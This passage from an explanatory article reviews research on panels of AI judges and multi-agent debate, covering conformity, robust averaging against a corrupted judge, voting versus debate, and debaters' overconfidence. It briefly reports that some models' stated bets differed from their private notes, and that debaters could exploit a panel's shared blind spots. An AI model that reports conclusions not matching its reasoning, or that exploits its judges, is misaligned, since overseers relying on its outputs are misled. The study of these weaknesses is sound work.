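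Other results are less favourable to juries. Seven judges were no more accurate than three. Making three copies of Claude reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges tended to give in to the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Asking for independent votes therefore seems safer than asking for agreement.

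Averaging numerical scores can make a panel unreliable even when its judges are independent. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical and experimental study of model juries, shows that one corrupted judge can bias the average without limit, and proposes a more robust kind of average that can tolerate the corruption of up to half the jury. This method doesn't protect against a blind spot that most of the judges share.

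None of these panels faced a debater trying to exploit it. Carro's debaters defended statements the researchers assigned, without knowing what the judges believed. They couldn't choose a question that most of the panel would get wrong, the way the debater with the preschool budget did. The results therefore measure how panels perform on average, not against a debater trained to find their shared mistakes.

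## Groups of models that debate without a judge

The panels in these experiments judged arguments between other models. In a separate method, usually called multi-agent debate, the debating models choose the answer themselves. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The group's answer is the one they all agree on or, if they don't all agree, the one most of them choose. Nobody assigns sides or rewards a winner, so a copy is free to change its answer.

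### A chest of gems

Du and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). One of their examples is a school math problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of $175+140+280=595$ gems.

Two copies of a model solve the problem separately. One answers 225 and the other 595. Each then reads the other's solution and answers again, this time giving 560 and 595. After another exchange, both answer 595.

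In their main tests, Du and colleagues used three copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, and two rounds:

| Accuracy in 2023 | One copy | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 77% | 81% | 85% |

Du and colleagues, who described the models as "agreeable", also saw groups settle on wrong answers. In a problem about a concert, the copies switched from the correct answer, 40, to 38.4.

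### Debate against a simple vote

Three copies of a model that each answer twice make six calls to the model. The same six calls could be used to generate six independent answers and take a vote, a method known as self-consistency. Debate is worth using only if it does better than this vote.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing each method about six calls. None of the five significantly beat a single answer written step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Du's method did worse than self-consistency on six of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible, all except competition mathematics. The comparison with a single answer is slightly unfair to Du's method, which didn't ask for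 step-by-step working and improved when that request was added.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two ingredients. Five copies answered, and the researchers counted the votes both before any debate and after it. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
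| Vote after the best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Debate looked good because it beat a single copy of the model, but the vote accounts for the gain. Voting without debate also needed only five answers, instead of the 15 for two rounds of debate. For Qwen, though, one benchmark explains the whole difference between the last two rows. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99% before debate and 76% after it, while the averages on the other six benchmarks were almost equal (73.2% before and 73.4% after). For Llama, voting before debate scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks.

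*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Adding models to the group generally raised accuracy, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered it.

### Why an exchange can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of belief. In it, each copy has a bag of counters, with a different colour for each possible answer, and answers by drawing a counter at random. After each round, it adds one counter for every answer it has seen, including its own.

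Suppose five copies each start with three counters for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five happen to answer correctly, each bag then holds eight right counters out of ten, and each copy's accuracy rises to 80%. If only one answers correctly, accuracy falls to 40%. On average, the rises and falls cancel out. If a bag holds $A$ counters, a share $p$ of them right, and $N$ copies answer, the expected share of right counters after the exchange is

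$$\frac{pA+pN}{A+N}=p.$$

A quantity that is expected to stay where it is, whatever has happened so far, is called a martingale.

Voting can raise accuracy without improving any individual copy. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. In this example, after the copies exchange answers once, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but they now tend to be right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 67% of the time.

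The proof assumes that the copies start with similar beliefs and that each counts the others' answers without judging their arguments. The second assumption removes the main reason for holding a debate, because a copy that could recognize a valid argument would move toward the right answer more often than away from it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which shows that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. One condition is that at least one model starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative.

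Experiments have to settle which assumptions are closer to real models. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the bag-of-counters model predicts. They then tried locking in every right answer as soon as a copy gave it, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. The gain shows how much accuracy debate loses when copies abandon right answers, but the method requires an answer key. Two practical substitutes, which steered copies toward the majority's answer, reached 76.3% at best, slightly below the accuracy of the vote before debate.

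### How groups lose right answers

Zhang and colleagues asked three copies of a model what a person having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". Although none of them had given a reason, all three switched after reading one another's answers, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter".

A model may also change its answer simply because somebody asks it to think again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore compared debate with reflection, in which each copy reconsiders the same number of times without seeing the others' answers. They used groups of three copies:

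| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 (could be chance) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changes of answer settled before the copy wrote any reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Debate made the groups slightly more accurate, but it also made them more likely to agree on a wrong answer. This matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use.

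To measure how much independence remained, Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters a group of three was worth. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies being right, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

Three copies of a model count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

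For the last two rows of the table, the researchers interrupted a copy just after it had read the others' messages and made it answer at once. In about half to two thirds of the cases where debate changed an answer, the copy already gave its new answer at that point, so the reasoning it would have written next often came after the decision. The other copies' reasoning did have an effect, which the bags of counters leave out. With Qwen, it shifted the answer about twice as strongly as their bare answers did, though an argument can change a model's answer without the model checking whether it is sound.

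*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that many models could be swayed by seeing only another model's answer. In cases where a model had kept its own answer when asked to reconsider alone, it switched to another model's answer 29% of the time. When one of the other models was right, switches that helped outnumbered switches that hurt.

Larger groups can do worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes teams of ten copies of a model that did better on hard questions when each copy corrected its own answers in isolation than when the copies debated. In the worst cases, copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and other copies' explanations overturned 70% of initially correct answers. Conformity was high even when each copy saw only two others.

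### Small models judging correctness

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) showed small models a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. In the debates, three models judged the solution, then criticized one another and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they never agreed, the majority decided.

No group that debated was more accurate than its strongest member working alone. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for one copy. The best group of different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member, again Qwen3-4B. This was only about a point above the average of its three members, so the debate mostly pulled the strongest model toward the two weaker ones. Laddha and colleagues think a confident wrong verdict can persuade a model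 to abandon a correct one.

Voting barely helped either, because the top models mostly made the same mistakes. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single model. Laddha and colleagues limit their conclusion about debate to this protocol and to yes-or-no verdicts, which give the models little to discuss. The models also had the reference answer, so their task was mostly comparison, and arguing could reveal less than it would on an unsolved problem.

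### Where later studies find gains

Different models are less likely to share mistakes, so one remedy is to mix them in a debate. Zhang and colleagues chose each speaker at random from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. With Du's method, the mixed group averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini debating itself and 69.9% for Llama debating itself. The mixed group did not beat voting on the seven benchmarks with results for both, where it averaged 80.0%, compared with 80.4% for self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini alone.

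Mixing models of different abilities can also make results worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that debate always lowered accuracy on a test of common sense, and that having more strong models than weak ones didn't guarantee a gain.

Giving copies of one model different roles also had mixed results. When Choi and colleagues assigned copies roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. On school mathematics, where the roles included a mathematician and a lawyer, voting scored 93.7% and the best form of debate scored 89.0%.

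Debate beat voting in *MADIAVE* (2025), where the task was to infer unstated features of a product from its description and picture. Using ten calls to GPT-4o each, debate was right 87.9% of the time and a majority vote 86.7%, while a single answer was right 85.7% of the time. One copy of the model may notice a detail in the picture that another has missed, so the copies have something useful to exchange. New evidence also helped in programming. In Zhang's tests with GPT-4o-mini, only one debate method beat a single step-by-step answer on a programming benchmark, by 85.6% to 78.1%. That method ran the programs and showed the models the results.

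Debate could also be useful for open-ended tasks such as essay writing, where the answers differ too much for a majority vote. Laddha and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate improved the evaluation of open-ended answers. But when Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model debate their summaries of news articles, the summaries' overlap with human-written ones hardly changed from round to round.

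### Changing one's mind for a good reason

A model in a group without a judge has to decide whether another model's argument is better than its own, whereas a debater with an assigned side in a judged debate can win without ever evaluating its own position. Groups of people were able to make this comparison in the card problem that Mercier and Sperber cite, where one person with the right argument could convince the rest. A majority vote would nearly always have failed because few people solve the problem alone.

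Groups of models seldom show that pattern. In Batra's experiment, when a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the majority's original answer 73% to 83% of the time. But most of these studies used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about how well the best current models respond to each other's arguments.

A good listener should also become less sure of a case when the other side answers it well. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Ten models held 60 debates on policy motions with assigned sides, and after each of three speeches they privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. Since one side must lose, the bets should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 at the end, when each model had read two speeches against its case. In 61.7% of the debates, both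 sides finished at 75 or higher.

Differences in ability can't explain this, because models debating identical copies of themselves also raised their confidence that they would win from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances at about 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more. Prasad and Nguyen found that some bets differed from the estimates in the models' private notes, so a model's stated bet may not match its reasoning.

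Language models can therefore give in too easily when asked to consider other answers, and grow too sure of themselves when told to win. This overconfidence depends heavily on the instructions. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think about why their opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1 during the debate.
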